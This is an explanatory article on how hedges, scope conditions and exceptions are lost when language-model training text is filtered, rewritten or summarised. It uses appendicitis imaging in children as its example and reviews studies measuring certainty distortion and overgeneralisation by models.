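# Lost qualifications in language model training data: how to detect and repair them

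## What a qualification is and where it can be lost

A *qualification* is any wording that limits a claim by indicating its certainty, scope, exceptions or source. Examples are "may", "in adults", "except in pregnancy" and "according to the manufacturer". Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, collect enormous amounts of text, filter it and often rewrite it before training a model on it. The trained model then writes its own answers. A qualification can be lost during filtering, rewriting, training or answering, while the claim it limited remains.

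In the United States, for example, the usual first scan for an adult with suspected appendicitis is CT (computed tomography, which builds an image from X-rays), but doctors prefer to start with ultrasound for a child. In *Evaluation of Complicated Intra-Abdominal Infections*, Gargano and Nelson (2026) explain that ultrasound avoids radiation and the need for sedation. They present the current advice of the Infectious Diseases Society of America in a table with separate columns for children, nonpregnant adults and pregnant adults.

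If "CT is the usual first scan for suspected appendicitis in adults" loses the words "in adults", a parent or junior doctor who reads it has no reason to think that a seven-year-old is different, and would ask for CT first. The scan would probably find the appendicitis, but it would expose the child to radiation. According to the *Swedish national guidelines for diagnosis and management of acute appendicitis*, CT catches about 95% of true cases in both children and adults, against 85–90% for ultrasound in children. *Medical Imaging and Pediatric and Adolescent Hematologic Cancer Risk* (2025) followed 3.7 million children and found that blood cancers became more common as the radiation dose from medical imaging rose. It estimated about 26 extra cancers per 10,000 by the age of 21 among children with a cumulative dose of at least 30 milligrays, a little over twice the dose from one CT scan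 of the head. This is an association, and the risk to any one child is small, but ultrasound avoids the radiation.

Even the full sentence leaves out the country, and the advice to use CT in adults depends on it. The Swedish guidelines make ultrasound the first choice in general and CT the second.

### Kinds of qualification

Each row below removes one qualification from a sentence about appendicitis.

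| Kind | With it | Without it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hedge*: wording that lowers the certainty of a claim | "This pain may be appendicitis." | "This pain is appendicitis." | A possibility becomes a diagnosis. |
| *Scope condition* (or domain limit): a statement of where a claim holds, such as for which people, doses, places or periods | "In adults, CT is the usual first scan." | "CT is the usual first scan." | Advice for adults becomes advice for children too. |
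| *Exception*: a case in which the claim fails | "CT is the usual first scan in adults, except in pregnancy." | "CT is the usual first scan in adults." | The advice now covers pregnant women. |
| *Source attribution*: a statement of who makes the claim | "According to one American society, CT comes first in adults." | "CT comes first in adults." | One society's recommendation becomes settled fact. |

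The boundaries are loose. "In nonpregnant adults" is a scope condition with an exception folded into it.

In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) drew on decades of linguistic research to sort expressions of certainty and uncertainty into weakeners ("about", "I think") and strengtheners ("undoubtedly"). Their strengtheners include factive verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true. Mentioning a source can weaken a claim, as "I heard" does, or strengthen it, as the name of a respected journal may. A rewriter can therefore lose a hedge without shortening the sentence, for example by changing "the scan suggests appendicitis" to "the scan confirms appendicitis".

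Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this *certainty distortion*, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewrite meant to preserve its meaning. In one example, a radiology report said that extra space behind the breastbone was possibly due to chronic lung disease, among other explanations. Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the space to the lung disease outright.

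### Why ordinary tests miss a lost condition

Without its scope condition, the CT sentence becomes a *generic*, a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "all" or "most". People accept generics that have exceptions, and this one is right for most adults. CT is also the *default answer*, the right answer when the question gives no special condition.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about suspected appendicitis, 90 about nonpregnant adults for whom CT is the right first scan and 10 about children for whom ultrasound is. A model that always answers "CT" scores 90%. If the test has no questions about children, the same model scores 100%. Both scores look good, but children are not a marginal group. In Sweden, the incidence of appendicitis peaks in adolescence.

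In *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*, Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026) found that established biomedical question sets mainly test recall of facts and the ability to chain facts together. None systematically checked whether the answer depends on the patient. The team built a set of 100 questions to check this. Google's Gemini 3 Pro drafted the questions, and the researchers filtered, reviewed and corrected them. One of their formal criteria is that the default answer must be correct in typical cases. One question is which scan doctors prefer for suspected appendicitis in children. The right answer is ultrasound, and the team lists CT as the default.

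The most direct test uses a *matched pair*: two questions that differ only in a condition that changes the right answer, such as "a man of 40" and "a girl of seven". If the model answers "CT" to both, it has made the error of *default carry-over*, giving the default answer although the question states a condition that makes it wrong. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) has a compact notation for the underlying behaviour. If A and B are two conditions in a prompt and *y* is the model's answer, then A overshadows B when

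p(*y* | A, B) ≈ p(*y* | A).

If A is "suspected appendicitis" and B is "the patient is seven", the formula describes a model that would give nearly the same answers without the child's age. This is an error only when B should change the answer. A model that correctly ignores the patient's eye colour also satisfies the formula.

### From source to answer

A condition has to get through seven steps between the page where a doctor wrote it and the answer that a parent reads.

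The first stage is *collection*, in which developers download web pages and run a program, an extractor, that turns each page's code into plain text. This step damages tables most. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three common extractors and found that one generally removes tables, another sometimes merges columns, and the third can lose the contents of cells. In Gargano and Nelson's table, the words "Children" and "Nonpregnant adults" appear only in the column headings. If the columns are merged, the appendicitis row still lists ultrasound and CT, but a reader can no longer tell which patient gets which. Li and colleagues did not count lost conditions, but they showed that the choice of extractor affects what a model learns from tables. Models trained on the three versions of the same table-rich pages scored 11.9, 3.7 and 1.6 on a test of questions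 about tables.

The next step is the *quality filter*, a program that decides which documents or passages enter the training data. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common design in which developers train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from general web text, score every page with it and keep the top fraction. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that one widely used pipeline, which also removes duplicates, keeps 2.1% of the original pool. A hospital's page on scanning children might fall below the cutoff while a general page that recommends CT stays in. A filter that favours careful writing might instead raise the share of qualified claims.

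*Rewriting* means using a language model to rephrase, shorten or reformat source text for training. Developers do it because good text is running short, and a rewritten page can pass a filter that the original failed. The risk is that rewriting compresses the text. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) found that a model guided only by a prompt tends to produce shorter, summary-like text, and that established prompt-based methods omit far more of the source's key points than a rewriter they trained to be faithful. Key points are not the same as qualifications, but "in adults" is the sort of phrase that a summary leaves out.

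In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across the whole collection. Even if a condition is present in every relevant document, the model can still follow a more frequent pattern that leaves it out. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial data that contained no false statements. They varied how far a common fact outnumbered a rarer one that shared most of its wording, from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. The rate at which the models gave the common answer to the rarer question rose linearly with the logarithm of this ratio. The error also became more frequent as the distinguishing words made up less of the sentence, and a qualification such as "in a child" can be a small part of its sentence.

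*Post-training* is the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Much of it rewards answers that people, or models used in their place, rate highly. If the raters like short, confident answers, a model can get a higher rating by omitting the condition.

When someone asks a question, at the *prompt and retrieval* step, many systems search a library and give the model the passages they find along with the question. Parekh and colleagues point out that such passages often describe a treatment, or a reason to avoid it, in isolation. A sentence may also refer to a limit stated elsewhere. In the abstract of *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Right Lower Quadrant Pain-Suspected Appendicitis* (2018), the experts call contrast-enhanced CT the most appropriate scan for "this patient population". A reader who sees only that sentence cannot know which population they meant.

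The last place a qualification can be lost is the *answer*. A model can leave out a condition even when it is in the model's context, for instance because the user asked for a single line.

The *retention rate* is the share of qualified source claims that keep their qualification through a processing step. Researchers often measure it with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or compares texts. A low rate at one step does not necessarily lead to a bad final answer. For example, the rule about children appears in many documents, and the model may need only some of them.

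### Factual error, calibration and boilerplate

A lost qualification is a mismatch between a text and its source, so a statement can lose a qualification and still be factually correct. If a researcher writes that a drug may cause a rash, and a model turns this into "the drug causes a rash", the new statement is stronger than its source supports, even if later trials prove it true. A fact-checker who knows only that the statement is true would miss the lost qualification.

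*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the model answers "CT, 90% sure" to each of the 100 questions above and is right 90 times, its calibration on this test is perfect, even though it is wrong about every child. Belem and colleagues likewise treat the certainty that a text expresses as separate from both factuality and calibration.

Boilerplate such as "consult a doctor" fits any medical answer equally well, so a reader can't learn from it where a particular claim stops holding. It is easy to mistake for a qualification because it sounds cautious. Experts use blanket caveats too, as when Gargano and Nelson note that all the society's recommendations apply to most people and have many exceptions. The warning is fair, but a parent who read it beside a bare recommendation of CT would not learn that children are one of the exceptions. A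 program that only counts cautious words would still score that answer as qualified.

Omitting a qualification is sometimes right. The American College of Radiology's *Suspected Appendicitis-Child* distinguishes five situations for children alone. When the clinical risk is low, it rates every scan, including ultrasound, as usually not appropriate. At intermediate risk, ultrasound is usually appropriate. After an unclear ultrasound, MRI (which uses no X-rays) and contrast CT are both usually appropriate. If doctors suspect a complication such as an abscess, contrast CT is the only scan rated usually appropriate. An answer that included all of this would be accurate but almost useless to a worried parent.

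A reasonable rule is that a condition belongs in the answer if it could apply to the person asking and would change what they do. The sentence about children can be left out for a man of 40. If the question gives no age, the model should state the condition or ask for the age. Training text is a harder case because nobody has asked anything yet. If a rewriter cuts "in adults", the eventual question could still be about a child.

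### In the text, learned, applied

When a model recommends CT first for a seven-year-old, we need to find out separately whether the qualification was in the training text, whether the model learned it, and whether the model applies it.

A wrong answer alone does not show which of these failed. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that an accuracy score treats a plain fact the model never stored and one it stored but cannot produce as the same error. To separate the two, they gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether each could complete the fact in its original setting. They then asked about the same fact in other words and in the reverse direction. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them reliably when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered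 many of the failures. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes another probe, which supplies only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the right answer and leaves the model to produce the rest.

Each of the facts Calderon and colleagues tested had a single fixed answer. A condition competes with a default answer that is usually right, so their percentages may not apply to conditions, but their method still does. A tester can give the model the start of a guideline passage on imaging in children and check whether it continues with "ultrasound". If it does, but then recommends CT when a parent describes a sick seven-year-old, the model learned the condition and failed to apply it, and adding more pages about children to the training data may be the wrong repair.

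Answering the question about the training text requires access to the data, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models. Even with access, finding a condition missing from both the data and the model's answers does not prove that the first absence caused the second, since the model might have ignored the condition anyway. A stronger test is *controlled removal*, in which researchers delete chosen qualifications from training text at random, train a model on the result and measure the effect.

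## Measuring changes in how certain a text sounds

Researchers can compare a document with a language model's rewrite of it without training a new model, because both exist as text. Belem and colleagues compared how certain the two texts sound. Their measure covers only certainty, so a rewrite that drops "in adults" can still get a perfect score. Changes of scope need separate measures.

Let c(*x*) be the certainty with which a text *x* expresses its main claim, from 0 (complete doubt) to 1 (no doubt). For a source *x* and its rewrite *x′*, the certainty difference is

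δ(*x*, *x′*) = c(*x′*) − c(*x*).

If "this pain may be appendicitis" becomes "this pain is appendicitis", δ is positive. The opposite change makes it negative, and a faithful rewrite leaves it at zero. The certainty distortion rate (CD) of a collection is the share of pairs in which certainty changed at all:

CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / (number of pairs).

CD is the sum of the rates of upward shifts (inflation) and downward shifts (deflation) in certainty. It counts slight and drastic shifts equally, so it measures how often certainty changes but not by how much.

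The formulas do not say where c comes from, and most of the difficulty lies there.

### Hedge lists and trained scorers

The oldest method is to count hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical list, which includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "likely", "unclear", and any word beginning with "seem" or "appear". It also lists strengtheners such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly". The program matches whole words, so it does not find "may" inside "maybe". It ignores a match if there is a negation in the three words before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as confident. This method takes very little computation, and anyone can check what it counted.

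Hedges account for only part of how certain a sentence sounds. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) asked trained annotators to rate how certain scientific findings sounded on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a finding had a correlation of only 0.55 with its rating, where 1 would be a perfect match. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" is openly uncertain but contains no listed hedge. When they used the frequencies of hedge words to predict the ratings of new findings, the predictions had a correlation of about zero with the actual ratings, largely because few of those findings contained a hedge.

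Adding terms to a word list helps less with new phrasings than with the ones used to choose the terms. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, built a tool that compares an AI system's stored memory of a conversation with the conversation itself. Kwon wrote a set of hedged and attributed phrasings that the tool's word lists missed, then added forty terms to catch them. The share caught rose from 25% to 92% on that set, but was only 14% on a similar set written afterwards. Three more rounds of additions from outside texts raised the second figure to 29%, from two of the fourteen cases to four. The tool's list of negations found 94% of negations in unseen text, but English has fewer ways to say "not" than to sound unsure.

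A language model finds more hedges than a word list does. Asked about one sentence at a time, the model in Kwon's test found 79% of the hedged sentences, against 62% for the word list, with about the same precision. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) checked 300 hedge extractions by hand and found that their model had missed none. Their texts were easier, though, because the prompt used to generate them had asked for at most one hedge per sentence.

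Detecting a hedge doesn't measure how much doubt it expresses. "Possibly" and "probably" are both hedges, but a rewriter that swaps one for the other changes the claim. Researchers have therefore trained models to estimate the degree of certainty. Pei and Jurgens fine-tuned SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to predict their annotators' ratings, and its predictions reached a correlation of 0.63 with those ratings. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, trained a similar classifier on four-point ratings. Belem and colleagues had to retrain it because the original was not public. Their version assigned the correct certainty level, out of three, to 61% of the test findings.

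These scorers rate one text at a time, so a researcher has to score the source and the rewrite separately, then subtract. To test this method, Belem and colleagues had two language models make minimal edits to scientific findings, raising the certainty in one version and lowering it in another. The retrained classifier detected the drop in certainty but missed the increase, with a median difference of −1.03 for the lowered versions and 0.04 for the raised ones on a scale from −2 to 2.

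The reason is that the original sentences can already score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for an increase. In one example, a finding "suggested" that the liver matters in a certain disease, and the Pei and Jurgens classifier rated its certainty 0.997 out of 1 despite the hedge. When the edit changed "suggested" to "strongly support", the score rose only to 0.999, although a reader who sees the two sentences side by side notices the difference at once. GPT-5.4 nano, a small general-purpose OpenAI model, showed the same problem when it scored each sentence from 0 to 1, with a median difference of about zero.

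General similarity scores can't replace a measure of certainty. They come from embeddings, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that software can compare. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used a popular embedding model to compare "Global warming is real" with other sentences. The similarity was 0.78 for a sentence saying that there is no doubt about it and 0.81 for one calling it a hoax. A high score therefore shows little more than that a rewrite stayed on topic.

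### Comparing both texts at once

Belem and colleagues therefore skip the separate scores and estimate δ directly, with GPT-5.4 mini as an LLM judge. The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is which. It first reasons about the wording of each, then rates which one states its main finding more confidently: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.

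The order of two texts can influence a language model's choice, so the researchers run every comparison twice, swapping the texts the second time. If both answers favour the same text but with different strength, the weaker answer counts. If they favour different texts, the pair counts as a tie. The result is a number from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to 2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

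Conflicting answers affected 7–13% of paraphrases of scientific findings and 10–18% of news rewrites, depending on which model had written the text. When a stronger model reviewed these conflicts, it called half of them ties and contradicted itself on another third, so treating conflicting answers as ties seems reasonable.

The judge also reports shifts where there are none. In a test with an earlier, three-option version of the prompt, it detected 99 of 100 edits that lowered certainty and 91 of 100 that raised it. But on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it reported a shift in 13 and gave inconsistent answers on 25. Any measured distortion rate therefore includes some noise, and a rate of around 13% may be almost all noise.

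Kwon got worse results with a judge that compares pairs. Of the 20 faulty entries among 44 real memory entries, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 30% and Claude Sonnet 5 found 50%. The rule-based tool found 95% but raised more false alarms. On 46 deliberately unusual phrasings, Haiku did better, with 92% to the tool's 58%. These sets are small, and the task included lost sources as well as lost hedges. Still, anyone using a judge on a new kind of text should first test it on that kind of text.

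### What the human ratings support

For their main validation, Belem and colleagues chose 240 pairs and recruited 138 people, of whom 129 passed the quality checks. Each rated 20 pairs on the judge's five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then compared each person's ratings with the average rating of everyone else. The mean rank correlation was 0.34 for people and 0.47 for the judge, which also outperformed the retrained classifier by 0.16.

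With agreement this low, a single verdict on one pair is weak evidence, whether it comes from a person or the judge. An average over roughly eleven people per pair is steadier, and the judge predicts that average better than a typical annotator does, although a single noisy annotator is easy to outperform. The judge is therefore reliable enough to compare rates across hundreds of sentences, but not to establish that a particular sentence has been distorted.

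People mostly disagree about shifts in certainty that are tiny or absent, so low agreement does not mean that certainty is purely a matter of taste. When three of the researchers labelled 150 of the edited pairs, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa, on a similar scale) was about 0.74 where an edit had deliberately changed the certainty and 0.22 where it had not. Training also helps. After several rounds of practice and discussion, Pei and Jurgens's annotators reached an alpha of 0.67 on single sentences. A team that needs reliable judgments on individual medical claims would probably do better with a few trained raters than with a crowd.

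### How often rewriting changes certainty

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they had selected for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased the findings or rewrote them for *The New York Times*, and paraphrased or simplified the X-ray sentences. The first five columns of numbers give the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed. The last two give the number of increases for each decrease.

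| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Average | Up/down, science | Up/down, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
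| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but rewriting does not inevitably inflate certainty. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on science text, and Llama lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

A heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it, so the choice of sources could create an imbalance by itself. To check this, the researchers compared equally large groups of very uncertain and very certain findings. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50–75% of the uncertain findings sound more certain, while the models made only 20–50% of the certain ones sound less certain.

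News rewriting increased certainty the most. Claude and Gemini often began with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find". Shortening explains part of the increase, since hedges take up words. But several models still raised certainty in about half of the news rewrites that were within one word of the original length, so a developer can't prevent the problem just by asking for rewrites as long as the source.

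Certainty changed less often in the X-ray sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has been trained on many general scientific claims and falls back on familiar wording, whereas it has no prior information about a particular patient's chest. The prompts may also have contributed. Only the prompt for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source, and a model following that instruction would have to replace phrases such as "may suggest".

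Larger models were not reliably better. In news rewriting, the share of rewrites that changed the text's certainty fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between two Gemini models. But it was 46.1% for the full-sized GPT-5.4, slightly worse than for nano. Most of the full-sized model's changes lowered certainty, with about 31% of its news rewrites less certain than the source and 15.1% more certain. On X-ray paraphrases, the three Claude models all scored between 27% and 29%.

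These percentages depend on what counts as a change. If only the judge's "clearly" verdicts count, the five models changed certainty in 4.3–15.6% of news rewrites instead of 44–75%. With the retrained classifier instead of the judge, the range was 29–42%. With both the judge and the classifier, certainty changed more often when science was rewritten as news than when it was paraphrased, and more often in science than in medicine, so these comparisons are more reliable than any single percentage.

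The judge found changed certainty in 23.9% of the news sentences that journalists had written about the same findings, a rate well below that of every model. Belem and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists did not work from the instructions given to the models and may have had other information and goals.

Other methods give quite different results for human reporting. Wührl and colleagues drew on the same collection of findings and had people rate each text separately. By this measure, certainty changed in 60% of pairs across news and tweets, and it rose in 33% of the news pairs. Separate ratings exaggerate change, since two raters can give different scores to equally certain texts. Pei and Jurgens applied their trained scorer to 6,586 matched findings and concluded that news reports were on average *less* certain than the abstracts. It therefore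 makes little sense to compare a model's rate from one method with a human rate from another.

### Whole documents

In a longer text, the judge first has to find the passage in the rewrite that corresponds to each source claim. Belem and colleagues tested this approach on 500 academic abstracts and 800 findings sections from X-ray reports. Certainty changed in 15–25% of the matched claims from abstracts, but in only 2–5% of those from X-ray reports. In the abstracts, the models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

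This version of the measure has weaker support. The researchers tested the medical judge on 160 edited pairs, but they also used those pairs to improve its prompt. They did not run a similar test on the judge for abstracts, and neither judge had independent human validation.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tracked individual findings in hospital documents and got much worse results. They used rules to extract 9,184 pairs of a cue and a finding, such as "possible" and "pneumonia", from 1,200 documents, and sorted the pairs into five levels of certainty. Three models then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for a patient. The researchers counted separately whether the new text kept each finding and whether it kept the finding's level of certainty. This separation is useful because there may be good reason to leave a finding out of a summary, but there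 is rarely good reason to turn a possible pneumonia into a definite one.

With an ordinary prompt, the models kept 33–55% of the findings. Of these, only 34–46% had the right level of certainty, and 38–45% had lost the cue altogether and read as definite. The models rarely added doubt (1–2%).

Much of the difference between 2–5% on one measure and around 40% on the other probably comes from what they count. The lower figure is an average over all sentences, and most sentences in an X-ray report sound certain and have no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues counted only findings with a cue and favoured documents with many levels of certainty. More than a third of their pairs are firm denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so their figures also include lost negations. Their extraction rules were right in 82% of the cases that two of the researchers checked by hand. Neither result is a general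 error rate for medical text, but a count per hedged finding is a better measure of what happens to a doctor's hedges than an average over all sentences.

The study also suggests that the models can identify the hedges they lose. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the right level to 78% of cues when the researchers asked it directly, yet it preserved the level of only 39–46% of the findings it kept. BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, would not have revealed the loss, because it stayed around 82% in every condition.

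### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

A web page may pass through more than one model before it reaches a training set. To see whether the errors build up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared every version with the original sentence.

For scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. The share with lowered certainty barely moved, and stayed under 15% for every model except Llama. In one chain, "there could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". A check that compares only neighbouring versions could miss this because each step looks small, but comparing the last version with the first would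 catch it.

It is unclear why the two kinds of text behave differently. The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings (4.84 against 1.54), so they may simply have had more to lose in later rounds. But the two kinds of text also differ in many other ways.

### Decoding and prompts

A language model normally picks each next word at random, in proportion to its probability, so an unlucky draw could replace "may" with "does". Greedy decoding removes this randomness by always taking the most probable word. In Belem and colleagues' tests on scientific findings, greedy decoding increased distortion by 9–20%, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. Apparently the confident wording was often the model's most probable choice.

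*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found a different effect on content. In chains of repeated translation, controlling the temperature (the setting for randomness) or using a more restrictive prompt can reduce the distortion of information. A developer who lowers the temperature to preserve facts may therefore lose more hedges.

Belem and colleagues reduced distortion but did not eliminate it by adding three instructions to the prompt, one after another: to preserve the meaning, to avoid making things up, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the last instruction removed most of the tilt towards certainty. For paraphrases, the ratio of increases in certainty to decreases fell from 1.4 to about 1.

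A collection can have a ratio of 1 even when many of its claims have changed in certainty. If a rewriter raises the certainty of 20 claims out of 100 and lowers that of another 20 by the same amount, the average of δ is zero, yet CD is 40%. Suppose "this pain may be appendicitis" becomes "this pain is appendicitis" in one document, and "the scan shows an abscess" becomes "the scan may show an abscess" in another. The collection is as certain as before, but both patients' records are wrong, and a model trained on them would learn from claims stated with the wrong certainty. To preserve claims, a developer has to compare each rewrite with its own source and reject or correct any whose certainty doesn't match. Belem and colleagues propose this as a next step but did not test it.

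Du and colleagues saw a similar limit with a prompt that told the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The prompt raised the share of findings with the right level of certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was only 62.5%. The gains were smaller in the rewrites for patients, who are least able to notice when the level is wrong.

Asking for more caution can also cause the opposite error, at least in newer models. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that the original paragraph did not support. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, Claude Opus 5.5's revisions had 0.08, and those by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 1.30. Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims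 and retracted another 8%. Two PhD students compared some of its changes with the full papers. Most of the retractions they checked corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When asked only to polish the text, none of the models added unsupported qualifications. Asking Astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph, without mentioning review, brought back about 80% of the effect. "Keep the certainty of the source" therefore looks like a safer instruction for rewriting training text than "make sure the claims are accurate", although none of these studies compared the two directly. The results also mean that a pipeline with a newer model needs to measure deflation as carefully as inflation.

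Belem and colleagues tested only English scientific and medical text, so their rates may not carry over to legal documents or to languages in which people hedge differently. They could not explain why the models' rewrites tend to sound more certain. A model's belief in a claim did not predict the direction of the change, and post-training is one of several possible causes. They measured the rewrites but did not train a model on them. If a rewriter turns "may" into "is" in 40% of a corpus, the corpus is wrong in those places, but these experiments do not show how much of the error a model trained on it would repeat.

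## Measuring changes in whom and what a claim covers

A claim can become broader without sounding more certain. In an article that Stuff (2025) republished from The Conversation, the philosopher Uwe Peters and the haematologist Benjamin Chin-Yee write that chatbots tend to turn statements such as "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective". Neither sentence contains a hedge, but the first is about the patients in one trial, while the second seems to be about anyone who might take the treatment.

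A summary can state a claim less certainly than its source but apply it more broadly. One medical abstract reported that aspirin led to more blood clots than the drug enoxaparin within 90 days of a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations. The summary added the hedge "suggests" but left out the osteoarthritis and the 90-day period.

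*CalBrief* (Fu, Kang and Zhao, 2026) is a small benchmark of 96 conclusions drawn from groups of AI papers. Its grading rules do not treat a conclusion as weak just because its scope is narrow. A conclusion gets the higher of two grades if its wording stays within what the papers measured and the evidence directly supports it.

### Three signs of a broader claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran the largest study of scope, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They looked for three features in the sentences that state a study's results.

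The enoxaparin sentence is one of their examples of a generic. The abstract describes what happened to a particular set of patients, but the summary makes a statement about the drug in general.

Changing the past tense to the present can also broaden a claim. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats a day than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which makes the result of one trial sound like a permanent fact about coffee.

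They also looked for recommendations. An abstract on how governments present information said its findings had "immediate implications for government communicators" but left readers to decide what to do. Claude 2 wrote that communicators "should consider" more formal designs.

A text with at least one of these features has a *generalized* conclusion, and a text with none has a *restricted* one. Let g(*x*) be 1 for a generalized text and 0 for a restricted one. A summary *x′* broadens its source *x* if g(*x*) = 0 and g(*x′*) = 1. Peters and Chin-Yee also report an overall rate for each model:

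overall rate = (share of summaries with g = 1) − (share of sources with g = 1).

The overall rate is the share of summaries that broadened their source minus the share that narrowed it. If 48 of 100 summaries are broader and 3 are narrower, the overall rate is 45%.

### How often models broadened the results

The researchers collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts and 600 on 100 full medical articles. Half the abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The researchers prompted the models in three ways, asking for a plain summary, for step-by-step work, or for a summary without inaccuracies. Two experts coded every text, and a third, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95.

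The next table covers the six newer models, which the team tested in March 2025 on the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of these abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, so a model could broaden at most 80 conclusions. The last two columns give the retention rate, calculated from the counts as the share of those 80 restricted conclusions that stayed restricted.

| Model | Broadened, plain prompt | Broadened, step by step | Broadened, accuracy prompt | Retention, plain | Retention, accuracy |
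|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 | 11% | 9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 | 40% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 | 64% | 16% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested | 68% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 | 83% | 90% |

The overall rates ranged from 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, depending on the prompt, and from −1% to 20% for the Claude models. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the abstracts. This slightly understates the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries had generalized conclusions twice as often as the abstracts did (40 against 20). Its overall rate of 20% was almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 21%, which the researchers count as a significant difference, though neither result meets the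 stricter threshold they set for this analysis.

Across models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the plain prompt (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when asked. The researchers suggest that "do not introduce any inaccuracies" might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, a similar request made GPT-6 Astra add unnecessary qualifications, so asking a model to "be accurate" seems an unreliable way to get it to keep the source's scope.

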